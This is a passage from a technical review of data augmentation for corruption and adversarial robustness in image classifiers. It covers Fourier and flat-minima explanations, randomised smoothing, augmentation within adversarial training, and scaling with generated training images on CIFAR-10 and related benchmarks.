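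Repainting made the generated images score much worse on the Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how closely generated images resemble real ones (lower is better). For CIFAR-10, the distance rose from 2.52 with no repainting to 52.03 with all images repainted. Training still worked best when a good share of the images were repainted. Siedel and colleagues suggest that generated images have convincing shapes but slightly wrong textures, and that style transfer removes those textures. This explanation fits the results, but they did not test it separately.

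Their main comparison is with NoisyMix, which combines AugMix with noise and mixup inside the network and which they describe as the leading method for CIFAR corruptions on the RobustBench leaderboard. These are the accuracies after 600 epochs:

| Dataset | New method, clean | New method, corrupted | NoisyMix, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 97.01 | 93.54 | 92.80 |
| CIFAR-100 | 83.12 | 74.90 | 72.78 |
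| TinyImageNet | 74.69 | 50.15 | 41.31 |

(The abstract gives 50.86% for TinyImageNet.) The small CIFAR-10 lead needs caution because the paper reports the best of three runs. CIFAR-10-C leaves little room for improvement, with corrupted accuracy only 3.5 points below clean accuracy. TinyImageNet-C is far from solved, and the study did not test full-size ImageNet-C. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) calls augmentation a dominant direction in this field.

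### Why the gains are uneven

A model's average accuracy across corruptions can rise even as its accuracy on some of them falls sharply. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) trained one WideResNet on CIFAR-10 with flips and crops only, and another with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation up to 0.1. The table gives the percentage of images each classified correctly.

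| Test images | Without noise training | With noise training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3 | 93.7 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 92.3 |
| Glass blur | 56.8 | 80.5 |
| Pixelation | 73.2 | 89.8 |
| Motion blur | 80.8 | 77.2 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 71.9 |
| Contrast | 82.3 | 57.0 |

Average accuracy over all the corruptions rose from 77.3% to 82.9%. But the mCE, which here is 100 for the network trained without noise, only fell to 98, partly because the error on images with altered contrast more than doubled.

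Yin and colleagues explain the pattern in terms of frequency. Any image is a sum of low-frequency waves, which vary gradually across the picture and form its broad areas of light and dark, and high-frequency waves, which vary from pixel to pixel and form fine detail. Natural images consist mostly of low frequencies. Fog and contrast changes act mainly on these, whereas Gaussian noise is equally strong at all frequencies and so obscures the weak high ones. A network trained on noise learns to ignore fine detail and depend more on the low frequencies, which fog disturbs.

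To check this, they added single waves of fixed strength to test images. The ordinary network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. The noise-trained one did far better at high frequencies and somewhat worse at the lowest. They also trained a network without noise but with a filter in front of it that removes high frequencies. The filter raised accuracy from 56.8% to 87.7% on glass blur and lowered it from 90.0% to 81.9% on fog, so relying on low frequencies can produce the same trade-off by itself.

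A corruption's frequency does not fully explain whether training on similar noise helps against it. Yin and colleagues built low-frequency noise that matched fog's average strength at every frequency, but training on it lowered accuracy on the heaviest fog from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suspect that a network can easily learn to ignore high frequencies but not low ones, which carry most of the image. The frequency pattern may also differ between models. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo, 2023) found that a model's sensitivity to each frequency depends on the dataset, training method and architecture.

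The Fourier account also helps explain why compressing the input as a JPEG is an inadequate defence. Compression can remove high-frequency changes, and PGD perturbations against an ordinary network contain relatively more of these than natural images do. But Yin and colleagues point out that the network is not robust at lower frequencies either, so an attacker can search there instead.

Similarity between the augmentation and the corruption seems to be a more general guide than frequency to whether an augmentation will help. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun and colleagues (2021) measured the distance between augmentations and corruptions in a feature space and found that augmentations helped most against the corruptions closest to them. When they tested recent methods on corruptions chosen to look unlike those in ImageNet-C,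 robustness dropped significantly.

The 2025 results follow the same pattern. Before the longer training runs, Siedel and colleagues' method gained 23.0 points over their baseline on the standard CIFAR-100 corruptions but 15.0 on the dissimilar set. On TinyImageNet, the gains were 24.6 and 13.7 points. Progress on the standard benchmark therefore overstates progress on corruptions in general, although more than half of the gain carries over to the dissimilar set.

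### The flat-minima account

*A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* tries to explain the link between augmentation and robustness through flat minima, which are minima of the loss where small changes to the parameters hardly raise the loss. Its central idea is that a small change to the input can have the same effect on the output as a small change to the parameters. To a first approximation, an input change $\delta$ shifts the output by $J_x\delta$ and a parameter change $\Delta$ shifts it by $J_\theta\Delta$, where $J_x$ and $J_\theta$ are matrices of derivatives. Because a network has far more input values than outputs, some $\delta$ can normally reproduce the effect of any small $\Delta$.

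Now suppose that augmentation produces images in every direction around each original, up to a distance $\gamma$, and that the network fits them all. The loss must then also stay low for every parameter change no longer than

$$\gamma \cdot \frac{\sigma_{\min}(J_x)}{\sigma_{\max}(J_\theta)}$$

where $\sigma_{\min}$ and $\sigma_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest singular values, the factors by which a matrix can stretch a vector. The paper combines this with an existing theorem that gives flat minima a tighter bound on error under changed test data. On CIFAR-100, it measures the two singular values as 0.20 and 52.56, so a neighbourhood of radius 0.1 around each image guarantees flatness only within about 0.0004 in parameter space.

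The assumption about directions is doubtful for real augmentations. An AugMix image depends on at most a dozen continuous random numbers (nine strengths, two free blending weights and $m$), and varying these cannot fill a neighbourhood in 3,072 dimensions. Augmentation also does not change the bound's term for the difference between the original training data and the test data, so the bound does not explain why noise training helps with shot noise and hurts with fog.

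The experiments test a looser version of the idea, in which methods with more images close to the originals should be more robust. These are the CIFAR-100 results:

| Augmentation | Images within distance 0.5 of the original (%) | Error on CIFAR-100-C (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 59.05 |
| AugMix | 9.93 | 42.64 |
| RandAugment | 3.78 | 46.59 |
| PixMix | 0.12 | 35.14 |
| DeepAug | 0.01 | 62.34 |
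| StyleAug | 0.00 | 70.92 |

DeepAug and StyleAug alter images with neural networks, and neither helps here on its own, as the theory predicts. But PixMix, which blends in fractals and other patterns, has the lowest error even though it produces few images near the originals. On ImageNet, AugMix and DeepAug produce almost the same share of nearby images, yet AugMix lowers the corruption error by 0.03 points and DeepAug by 12.69. The ImageNet experiment was run only once, with short training. On CIFAR-10-C, DeepAug and StyleAug together have an error of 24.84%, compared with 30.54% for plain training, although neither produces a meaningful number of nearby images.

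A simpler possible explanation for StyleAug's failure is that the network learned poorly from badly distorted pictures, since its clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 64.82% to 38.76%. Siedel and colleagues enlarged the images before applying style transfer and left some of them unstylized. In their experiments, style transfer alone raised CIFAR-100-C accuracy by 13 points.

Flatness also doesn't predict resistance to attacks. Adding AugMix to single-step adversarial training on CIFAR-10 made the minima flatter by all three of the paper's measures and reduced corruption error from 24.12% to 15.39%, but error under PGD at 8/255 rose from 94.55% to 98.40%. Nearby images may well be useful, but the evidence doesn't support flatness as a general explanation of robustness.

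### Randomised smoothing

None of the methods so far proves anything about a particular image. Randomised smoothing, a method from Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), does. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, describe its usual form. An engineer trains a classifier $f$ on images with added Gaussian noise. At test time, the program makes many copies of the input, adds fresh noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. With unlimited copies, the result would be the smoothed classifier

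$$h(x) = \arg\max_c \; \Pr\big[f(x+\eta) = c\big], \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

If the two most likely classes have probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ under the noise, no change of Euclidean length below

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_1) - \Phi^{-1}(p_2)\Big)$$

can alter the answer, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Since $p_2$ is at most $1 - p_1$, the radius is at least $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_1)$, and this simpler formula needs only the top class.

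The guarantee holds because an attacker who moves the image by a short distance $r$ also moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by $r$, and the old and new clouds overlap heavily. In the worst case for the defender, the copies that $f$ assigns to the top class all lie on one side of a flat boundary, and the attacker pushes the cloud straight across it. The top class then keeps a probability of

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_1) - r/\sigma\big)$$

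This stays above one half, so the class keeps its majority, as long as $r < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_1)$. The calculation makes no assumption about how $f$ works, so the guarantee covers adaptive attackers who know everything about $f$.

With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p_1 = 0.9$, the radius is $0.5 \times 1.28 \approx 0.64$. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR image by 8/255 gives a perturbation of length about 1.74, which the certificate doesn't cover. If the attacker changes every value equally, a radius of 0.64 allows just under 3/255 per value. Certifying a radius of 1.74 would require a top-class probability of about 99.97% at $\sigma = 0.5$, or 96% at $\sigma = 1$, where the noise is as large as the whole brightness range. Prach and Lampert mostly use a radius of 36/255, or 0.14, about a twelfth of 1.74, which they call common in the literature.

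The program has to estimate $p_1$ from a finite number of copies. If the classifier assigns 900 of 1,000 copies to one class, the true probability could be a little lower than 0.9. A lower limit at 99.9% confidence is about 0.87, which reduces the radius from 0.64 to about 0.56. The certificate therefore has a small chance of being wrong.

The proof does not require the network to have been trained on noise. Without that training, however, its votes would probably be split among classes, and the simpler formula gives a radius only if $p_1$ exceeds one half. Training on noise makes the votes agree. A noise-trained network that classifies each image only once has no certificate, even if it handles random noise well.

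The certificate also guarantees little about ordinary corruptions. Brightening every pixel value by 0.1 looks mild, but the change has a length of about 5.5, far outside the radius of 0.64. The voting also takes a lot of computation, usually several thousand predictions per input according to Prach and Lampert. They favour Lipschitz networks, whose architecture limits how much any input change can affect the output, because these provide a guarantee from a single prediction.

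## Augmentation inside adversarial training

Adversarial training provides no certified guarantee of robustness, but it needs only one prediction per image and is the standard way to resist attacks at a budget of 8/255. For several years, stronger augmentation seemed useless in adversarial training. Researchers have since gained roughly two to four points of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, either by averaging the network's parameters during training or by fitting the augmentation to the network.

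### The objective and one training step

Adversarial training replaces the loss on an augmented image with the highest loss an attacker could cause near it:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_{T}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell\big(f_\theta(T(x_i)+\delta),\, y_i\big)\Big]$$

The condition under the maximum limits the change to each pixel value to $\epsilon$. With the settings from *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020), one step on CIFAR-10 goes like this:

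1. Augment. The program draws a transformation $T$ for each image in the batch and computes $T(x)$.
2. Attack. It runs PGD against the current network, with ten steps of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255.
3. Update. It computes the loss on the attacked images and moves the parameters to lower it.

Augmentation comes before the attack because a later transformation could weaken the perturbation. Blending two attacked images with $\lambda = 0.7$, for instance, would shrink the perturbation of the main image to 70% of its size. Each PGD step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, about as much computation as an ordinary training step, so adding ten PGD steps to each training step multiplies the total computation by roughly eleven.

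### Robust overfitting

An adversarially trained network can get worse at resisting attacks on test images while it keeps improving on the training images. Rice and colleagues called this robust overfitting. On CIFAR-10, their network's robust accuracy on test images peaked at 56.8% shortly after epoch 100, when training first lowered the learning rate (the size of the parameter updates), then fell to 48.6% by the end of training. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, it fell from 37.3% to 14.5%. Clean accuracy usually keeps rising during this decline, so an engineer who monitors only clean accuracy won't notice the problem.

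Neither gentler learning rate schedules nor changing the size of the network prevented the decline, but early stopping avoided most of it. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images, measured robust accuracy on them during training, and kept the saved copy of the network, or checkpoint, that did best. A ResNet-18 checkpoint chosen this way had 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set, 0.2 points below the checkpoint that did best on the test set itself.

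Early stopping also allowed the original PGD method to match TRADES, a newer form of adversarial training. TRADES had reported 56.6% robust accuracy, which had seemed a clear improvement over PGD.

### Early stopping or augmentation?

Rice and colleagues tested Cutout and mixup at a range of strengths and found that they added almost nothing to early stopping as a remedy for overfitting in adversarial training. Augmentation was an obvious remedy to try, especially since theoretical work had suggested that adversarial training needs more data than ordinary training. At the end of training, the best settings gave robust accuracies of 51.2% for Cutout and 50.9% for mixup, compared with 53.1% for early stopping alone. Picking the best checkpoint raised them to 53.3% and 53.7%. Weak settings did not prevent overfitting, and strong ones kept the network from learning enough. At least two other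 groups also concluded that augmentation beyond padding, cropping and flipping did not help.

Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, reached a different conclusion by adding weight averaging. The program keeps a second set of parameters $\theta'$ and updates it after every training step:

$$\theta' \leftarrow \tau\theta' + (1-\tau)\theta$$

Training continues with $\theta$, but the finished classifier uses $\theta'$. At $\tau = 0.999$, about 63% of the weight in the average falls on the last 1,000 steps, or roughly ten epochs in this set-up.

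Averaging parameters can work like averaging the predictions of many networks. If the output is close to linear in the parameters over the range that training covers, then for snapshots $\theta_k$ with weights $w_k$,

$$f_{\sum_k w_k\theta_k}(x) \;\approx\; \sum_k w_k f_{\theta_k}(x)$$

Combining predictions helps only if the snapshots make different mistakes. If three snapshots each misclassified a different third of the images, a majority vote would get every image right, but voting wouldn't help if all three misclassified the same third. The snapshots must also be good individually, and robust overfitting makes the later ones worse. Augmentation can therefore help by keeping the later snapshots strong, even if it doesn't improve the best one.

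The measurements fit this account. Rebuffi and colleagues compared three snapshots from one CutMix run that had about the same total robust accuracy. On average, each snapshot made errors on 888 of the 10,000 test images that the other two got right. Longer averaging always helped CutMix, but with padding and cropping the best $\tau$ was 0.9925, an average over little more than one epoch. Combining the predictions of two separately trained networks added 1.25 points with padding and cropping and 3.82 with CutMix. By the same figures, a single CutMix network scored about 52.5%, below the pad-and-crop network, so Rice and colleagues' negative result still holds without averaging.

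The main experiment used a WideResNet-28-10 with 36 million parameters, trained for 400 epochs with the TRADES loss:

$$\ell\big(f_\theta(x), y\big) + \beta \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big[f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big]$$

Here $x$ is the augmented image. The loss rewards a correct answer on that image and penalises the network if an attack changes its prediction, and $\beta$ sets the balance between the two. To evaluate the networks, Rebuffi and colleagues ran two versions of Auto-PGD from AutoAttack and then MultiTargeted, an attack that tries each wrong class in turn. They trained two networks per setting and used separate validation images to choose between them.

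With weight averaging, padding and cropping gave 54.44% robust accuracy. Mixup added 0.91 points and CutMix added 3.06. These are some of the results for other networks, as percentages:

| Network | Pad and crop, clean | Pad and crop, robust | CutMix, clean | CutMix, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83.12 | 50.52 | 80.57 | 52.28 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 84.32 | 54.44 | 86.09 | 57.50 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 86.02 | 57.17 | 87.25 | 60.07 |

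The 60.07% was a record for CIFAR-10 without extra data in 2021, but it required a network with 267 million parameters. On the small ResNet-18, CutMix lowered clean accuracy by 2.55 points. It gained only half a point on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, where a picture often contains several digits and a pasted patch can make the label ambiguous.

Mixup worked best at $\alpha = 0.2$, which leaves most images almost unblended, while Cutout and CutMix worked best with large patches. Rebuffi and colleagues suggest that adversarial training needs intact edges and textures. Blending disturbs these across the whole image, whereas a pasted patch disturbs them only at its border.

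### Hardness and diversity

Li and Spratling made a stronger claim in *Data augmentation alone can improve adversarial training*, which is that the right augmentation beats early stopping even without weight averaging. They describe augmentations by two properties. Hardness measures how much easier the augmented images are to attack:

$$\text{hardness} = \frac{\text{robust accuracy on the original test images}}{\text{robust accuracy on the augmented test images}}$$

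The hardness of an augmentation is a network's accuracy on the original images divided by its accuracy on the augmented ones, both measured under a 50-step PGD attack. The network is adversarially trained without augmentation. If it classifies 45% of the original images and 30% of the augmented ones correctly under attack, the hardness is 1.5.

Diversity is the amount of variation at a given hardness. An engineer can increase it by using more types of transformation, by applying a transformation at more positions in the image, or by varying its strength around the same average.

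Li and Spratling separated the effects of hardness and variation by training networks with one transformation at a time, at up to seven levels of hardness and with as little variation as possible. Some mild transformations raised both clean and robust accuracy. As hardness increased, clean accuracy began to fall, while robust accuracy kept rising because the network overfitted less. When hardness increased further, both fell.

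The likely reason is that a small network lacks the capacity both to classify very difficult altered images and to keep its prediction constant around each of them. Robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, since an image the network misclassifies without an attack also counts as an error under attack. A large enough loss of clean accuracy therefore cancels the benefit of less overfitting.

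More diverse augmentation generally improved both robust and clean accuracy. For example, both rose as the pool of transformations grew from zero to ten. Cutout also worked much better when the blanked-out square changed position each time than when it stayed in the same place throughout training.

They used these findings to design an augmentation scheme called IDBH (Improved Diversity and Balanced Hardness). It flips the image, applies a new crop called Cropshift, changes the image's colour or shape, and erases a random region. Cropshift cuts out a rectangle and moves it to a random place in the frame. They chose the strengths and probabilities of these transformations by grid search. The table shows robust accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, without weight averaging. The WideResNet-34-1 is a narrow network with less than a twentieth of the ResNet-18's parameters.

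| Augmentation | ResNet-18, best | ResNet-18, final | WideResNet-34-1, best | WideResNet-34-1, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pad, crop and flip | 48.21 | 42.46 | 45.11 | 43.84 |
| Cutout | 49.18 | 47.75 | 45.22 | 44.43 |
| CutMix | 49.73 | 48.09 | 45.10 | 44.49 |
| AutoAugment | 49.15 | 48.71 | 42.62 | 43.28 |
| TrivialAugment | 48.83 | 48.62 | 42.06 | 41.92 |
| IDBH | 50.74 | 49.99 | 46.15 | 45.65 |

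AutoAugment is a set of transformation sequences that an automatic search selected for ordinary training. Like TrivialAugment, it nearly eliminates robust overfitting on both networks, but it is too hard for the narrow network and lowers that network's robust accuracy. The final ResNet-18 checkpoint trained with IDBH beats the best pad-and-crop checkpoint by 1.78 points. On the larger WideResNet-34-10, IDBH raised the best result from 53.42% to 55.83%, and adding weight averaging raised it to 57.70%.

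Li and Spratling picked the "best" checkpoints by their results on the test set, which slightly inflates those checkpoints' scores. Rice and colleagues' test with held-out images suggests the effect is small. It is less clear why Cutout's best checkpoint gains a point here but gained nothing in the 2020 experiments. The attacks and patch sizes differed, and either difference could be responsible.

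*Revisiting and Advancing Adversarial Training Through A Simple Baseline* (2023) also uses IDBH. It reports identical results for its best and final checkpoints, with and without weight averaging, so robust overfitting can disappear with the right training settings.

### Single transformations and varied sets

Diversity is also valuable on long-tailed data, in which a few classes have most of the examples. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Long-Tailed Distributions*, Yue, Mou and colleagues (2024) trained a ResNet-18 on a long-tailed version of CIFAR-10. During training, they corrected for the imbalance by adding to each class score a term that grows with the class's number of examples.

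They then restricted RandAugment to one of its 14 operations at a time. Only contrast changes improved robust accuracy over the same training without RandAugment, and three operations (solarising, automatic contrast and histogram equalisation) clearly lowered it. The full RandAugment set improved it, as did AutoAugment, TrivialAugment, AugMix, mixup, Cutout and CutMix. Cutout is a single operation, but its position can vary a great deal, so its success is compatible with the diversity explanation. Many of the single transformations that Li and Spratling tested on balanced data also did better than no augmentation.

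These comparisons used 20-step PGD, which can overstate the robustness of methods that use soft labels. Li, Qiu and Spratling (2023) found in *AROID* that an adversarially trained network with CutMix kept 60.1% accuracy under PGD but only 53.3% under AutoAttack. The long-tailed result also holds under AutoAttack, where Yue and colleagues' combination of class correction and augmentation beat RoBal, the previous method for long-tailed data, by 6.66 points on a WideResNet-34-10. On the ResNet-18, class correction alone only matched RoBal, so augmentation probably accounts for most of the gain.

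Yue and colleagues also found that RoBal appeared immune to robust overfitting because of the learning-rate schedule in its code. The published schedule lowers the learning rate twice, but the code lowered it every epoch after the 60th, to about $10^{-26}$ by the end. The network had practically stopped learning, so it could not overfit further. With the published schedule, robust accuracy declined in the usual way.

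### A policy for each image

IDBH applies the same recipe to every image throughout training. AROID instead trains a second network, the policy network, to choose augmentations for each image. The policy network takes the image as input and outputs probabilities for different flips, crops, colour or shape changes, and erasures. AROID samples one of each, applies them in order, and then computes the attack.

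Each sampled augmentation gets a score:

$$\underbrace{\ell_{\text{target}}(\hat{x}+\delta) - \ell_{\text{target}}(\hat{x})}_{\text{vulnerability}} \;-\; \lambda\,\underbrace{\big(\ell_{\text{plain}}(\hat{x}) - \ell_{\text{plain}}(x)\big)}_{\text{distortion}}$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is the augmented image, "target" is the network in training, and "plain" is a fixed network trained on unaugmented images. Li and colleagues call the second term affinity. The score is high if an attack raises the target's loss a lot but the augmentation alone barely raises the plain network's loss. Suppose an attack raises the target's loss from 1.0 to 2.2, while augmentation raises the plain network's loss from 0.1 to 0.6. With $\lambda = 0.4$, the score is $1.2 - 0.4 \times 0.5 = 1.0$.

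The program cannot compute a gradient through operations such as equalisation, so it tries several augmentations per image and raises the probability of those that score above average. Another penalty keeps any probability from becoming too large or too small. Without this penalty, the policy settled on a few operations, and the robust accuracy of a ResNet-18 dropped from 50.57% to 22.47%.

On a WideResNet-34-10, AROID reached 55.91% under AutoAttack, compared with 55.29% for IDBH and 52.26% for padding and cropping. It also had the highest clean accuracy, 88.99%. With weight averaging, AROID reached 56.67% and CutMix 56.03%. AROID's lead over other good augmentations is therefore modest. On a ResNet-18, sampling uniformly from AROID's operations gave 49.18%, against 48.21% for padding and cropping. The varied set of operations therefore contributed about one point, and learning the policy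 added another 1.4. The gain was larger on ImageNet, where AROID raised robust accuracy from 36.22% to 40.40% at a budget of 4/255, although Li and colleagues ran that experiment only once.

### Separate normalisation for strong augmentation

Addepalli, Jain and Babu (2022), in *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training*, found that AutoAugment lowered robust accuracy by 1.9 points on a ResNet-18 and by 1.6 points even on the larger WideResNet-34-10. They argue that a recoloured image of a cat still produces cat-like features in the network's later layers, but its pixel values differ greatly from those of test images. Because attacks change pixels, the perturbations differ too, and the robustness the network learns from them transfers poorly to test images.

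Their method, DAJAT, trains on a simple version of each image (padded, cropped and flipped) together with one or more AutoAugment versions. The versions share most of the network but have separate batch normalisation, an operation that rescales a layer's activations $g$:

$$\hat{g} = \gamma\,\frac{g-\mu}{\sigma} + b$$

The mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ come from the data, and the network learns $\gamma$ and $b$. DAJAT keeps separate sets of these four quantities for simple images and AutoAugment images, and uses only the simple-image set at test time. It also uses a consistency penalty like AugMix's.

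When training used three AutoAugment versions and a single set of normalisation values instead of separate sets, robust accuracy fell from 51.81% to 43.57%. Removing the consistency penalty as well lowered it to 4.20%.

Attacking several versions of each image would take a lot of computation, so DAJAT uses two PGD steps per version instead of ten. Two-step training tends to become unstable at the full budget, so DAJAT starts with a small budget and raises it steadily while the learning rate falls. It also averages the weights and uses adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which trains the model against small harmful changes to its weights. The table compares DAJAT with TRADES plus AWP for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Times are for two V100 graphics processors.

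| Method | Clean (%) | AutoAttack (%) | Epochs | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES with AWP | 80.47 | 49.87 | 110 | 228 |
| The same with weight averaging | 81.99 | 51.45 | 200 | 228 |
| DAJAT, one AutoAugment version | 85.60 | 51.06 | 110 | 160 |
| DAJAT, two versions | 85.99 | 51.48 | 110 | 219 |
| DAJAT, three versions | 86.67 | 51.56 | 110 | 280 |

DAJAT with two versions gains four points of clean accuracy and almost no robust accuracy over the longer-trained baseline, but it takes about half the total time. When Addepalli and colleagues also trained DAJAT for 200 epochs, with more attack steps, its robust accuracy reached 52.50%. The benefit was larger where data were scarcer. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, two versions raised robust accuracy from 57.40% to 62.31%.

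### What the gains cost

Weight averaging adds very little overhead, since the program only has to store and update one more copy of the parameters. Searching for a good augmentation can take far more computation than using it. The IDBH search for a ResNet-18 took 413 hours on an A100 graphics processor, because every candidate required a complete adversarial training run.

AROID learns its policy during training, which took 9.5 hours in the same comparison. In the worst case, it adds 43.6% to the computation of adversarial training. Updating the policy less often and trying fewer augmentations per image cuts this to about 10%, but lowers robust accuracy by 0.05 points and clean accuracy by one point on the ResNet-18. An engineer can also reuse a saved policy with little extra computation. On a WideResNet-34-10, a reused policy gave 55.61% robust accuracy, compared with 55.91% for one learned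 alongside the network.

Li and colleagues tested whether the computation would be better used on a larger network. Networks with 42% to 44% more parameters, trained with padding and cropping, reached at most 52.98%, about three points less than AROID. But the choice of augmentation matters much less when data are plentiful. With 50 million generated images in the training set, AROID improved robust accuracy only from 63.39% to 63.56%, because the extra images had already removed most of the overfitting.

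## Generated images as extra data for adversarial training

Most of the progress in robust accuracy since 2021 has come from training on images from generative models. On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255, CutMix with weight averaging reached 60.07% robust accuracy. Networks trained on tens or hundreds of millions of generated images have reached 70% to 75%, even though the generators learned from the same 50,000 training images.

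### Why robust learning needs more data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved that learning to resist attacks can take far more examples than learning to classify ordinary inputs. The proof covers only simple artificial data, but it holds for every training algorithm and type of model. Their experiments on standard image datasets showed a similar gap.

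A small calculation shows how such a gap can arise. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixel values. In class A, each value averages +1 or -1 in a fixed pattern, and in class B the signs are reversed. Every value has random noise with a standard deviation of 4. The learner estimates the class A pattern by averaging its training images, after reversing the signs of those from class B. To classify a new image, it multiplies each pixel value by the matching value in the estimate, adds up the products, and chooses class A if the total is positive.

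| Training images | Average total for a class A image | Standard deviation of the total | Drop caused by an attack with a budget of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 1,700 | 16,500 |
| 16 | 10,000 | 600 | 5,800 |

A classifier trained on one image can label ordinary images almost perfectly, but an attacker can change nearly all of its answers. With 16 training images, the same attack almost always fails. The estimate from a single image contains many small errors, which mostly cancel on an ordinary image but add up under attack.

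Training on more real images improves adversarial robustness. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) reports that the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 2020 was 57.14% without extra data and 65.87% with additional unlabelled photographs. The photographs came from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection from which CIFAR-10 was drawn. Few tasks have such a reserve of matching images, so researchers tried to generate them.

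### From generator to training batch

The procedure in Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, is now a common recipe. (This is not the Wang who proposed the Universal Adversarial Augmenter.)

1. Train a generator. They use EDM, a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it over about 20 steps until a picture remains. For CIFAR-10, it learns only from the original training images.
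2. Sample and label. They generate 5 million pictures. EDM takes a class as input, so every picture comes with a label. Earlier work used a generator without class input, so the labels had to come from a classifier.
3. Filter. An ordinary classifier scores the pictures, and the program keeps the top 20% of each class, 1 million in all. For larger sets, Wang and colleagues skip this step and keep everything.
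4. Mix. Each batch contains 30% original and 70% generated images, or 20% and 80% for the larger sets.
5. Train adversarially. They use the TRADES loss with ten PGD steps and weight averaging, but no CutMix.

An epoch is still 50,000 images, so adding generated images doesn't make it take longer. If 20% of the images in each epoch are originals, then over 2,000 epochs the network trains on each original 400 times, but on each of 50 million generated images only once or twice.

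### Results on CIFAR-10

Rebuffi and colleagues' preprint later became two papers, the CutMix study in the previous section and *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021). The highest figures come from two later works, *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) and *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025). The table gives accuracy as percentages. "Images processed" counts every image each time the network trains on it.

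| Work | Network | Generated images (millions) | Images processed (millions) | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CutMix only | WideResNet-70-16 | 0 | 20 | 87.25 | 60.07 |
| Rebuffi and colleagues | WideResNet-70-16 | 1 | 40 | 88.54 | 64.20 |
| Gowal and colleagues | WideResNet-70-16 | 100 | 100 | 88.74 | 66.10 |
| Wang and colleagues | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 | 100 | 93.25 | 70.69 |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 | 500 | 93.68 | 73.71 |
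| Wu and colleagues | ViT-L/2 | 50 | 500 | 95.76 | 74.97 |

The WideResNet-70-16 has 267 million parameters, the WideResNet-94-16 roughly 365 million, and the ViT-L/2 about 300 million. The 64.20% result also used CutMix.

The generator, the number of images and the length of training all change from row to row, so the table can't show which matters most. Results for the smaller WideResNet-28-10 are more informative. Gowal and colleagues' network reached 63.38% after 2,000 epochs with 100 million images from DDPM, an older diffusion model. Wang and colleagues' network reached 63.35% after 400 epochs with 1 million EDM images. The better generator made up for a hundredfold difference in the number of images, although the new way of labelling may have contributed. Adding images and training for longer then raised the result to about 67%. A larger pool eventually stopped helping a network of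 this size, as a run with 20 million images and 2,400 epochs (67.31%) slightly beat one with 50 million images and 1,600 epochs (67.17%).

The ViT-L/2 is a vision transformer that cuts each image into patches of 2 by 2 pixels and learns which patches to relate to each other. Such networks overfit easily on small datasets, and generated images make up for this. Longer training also raised the ViT-L/2's robust accuracy, from 72.17% after 2,000 epochs to 74.97% after 10,000.

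Wu and colleagues measured that figure themselves. Researchers usually compare such claims on the leaderboard from *RobustBench: a standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, which evaluates networks with AutoAttack. The ranking changes as groups submit new networks, so 74.97% may not be the current record. Robust accuracy remains much lower on harder datasets such as CIFAR-100, where the same approach reached 44.07%.

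### Scaling laws and the predicted plateau

Bartoldson and colleagues asked how far this approach could go. They trained WideResNets of eight sizes, from 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million generated images. They also varied image quality, with a Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) of 35.54 for the worst images and 1.65 for the best. One of the formulas they fitted to the test loss can be written as

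$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B\,(1+F)^{v}}{D^{\beta}} + E\,(1+F)^{u}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training images and $F$ their FID. The loss $L$ combines performance on clean and attacked images, and the remaining letters are fitted constants. A larger network reduces $A/N^\alpha$, and more images reduce the term containing $D$. The last term is a floor that only better images can lower. It is 0.56 for images with an FID of 1.76 and 0.48 for hypothetical perfect ones. The formula also predicted the loss well for two sets of generated images that had played no part in the fit.

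With good images, ten times as much computation is best used for a network about three times as large and slightly more than three times as many images. With the worst images, adding more helps little, and most of the computation should go into a larger network. By this standard, Wang and colleagues' network was too large for the amount of data. With the same computation, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network with 79 million parameters that reached 71.59%, about a point higher.

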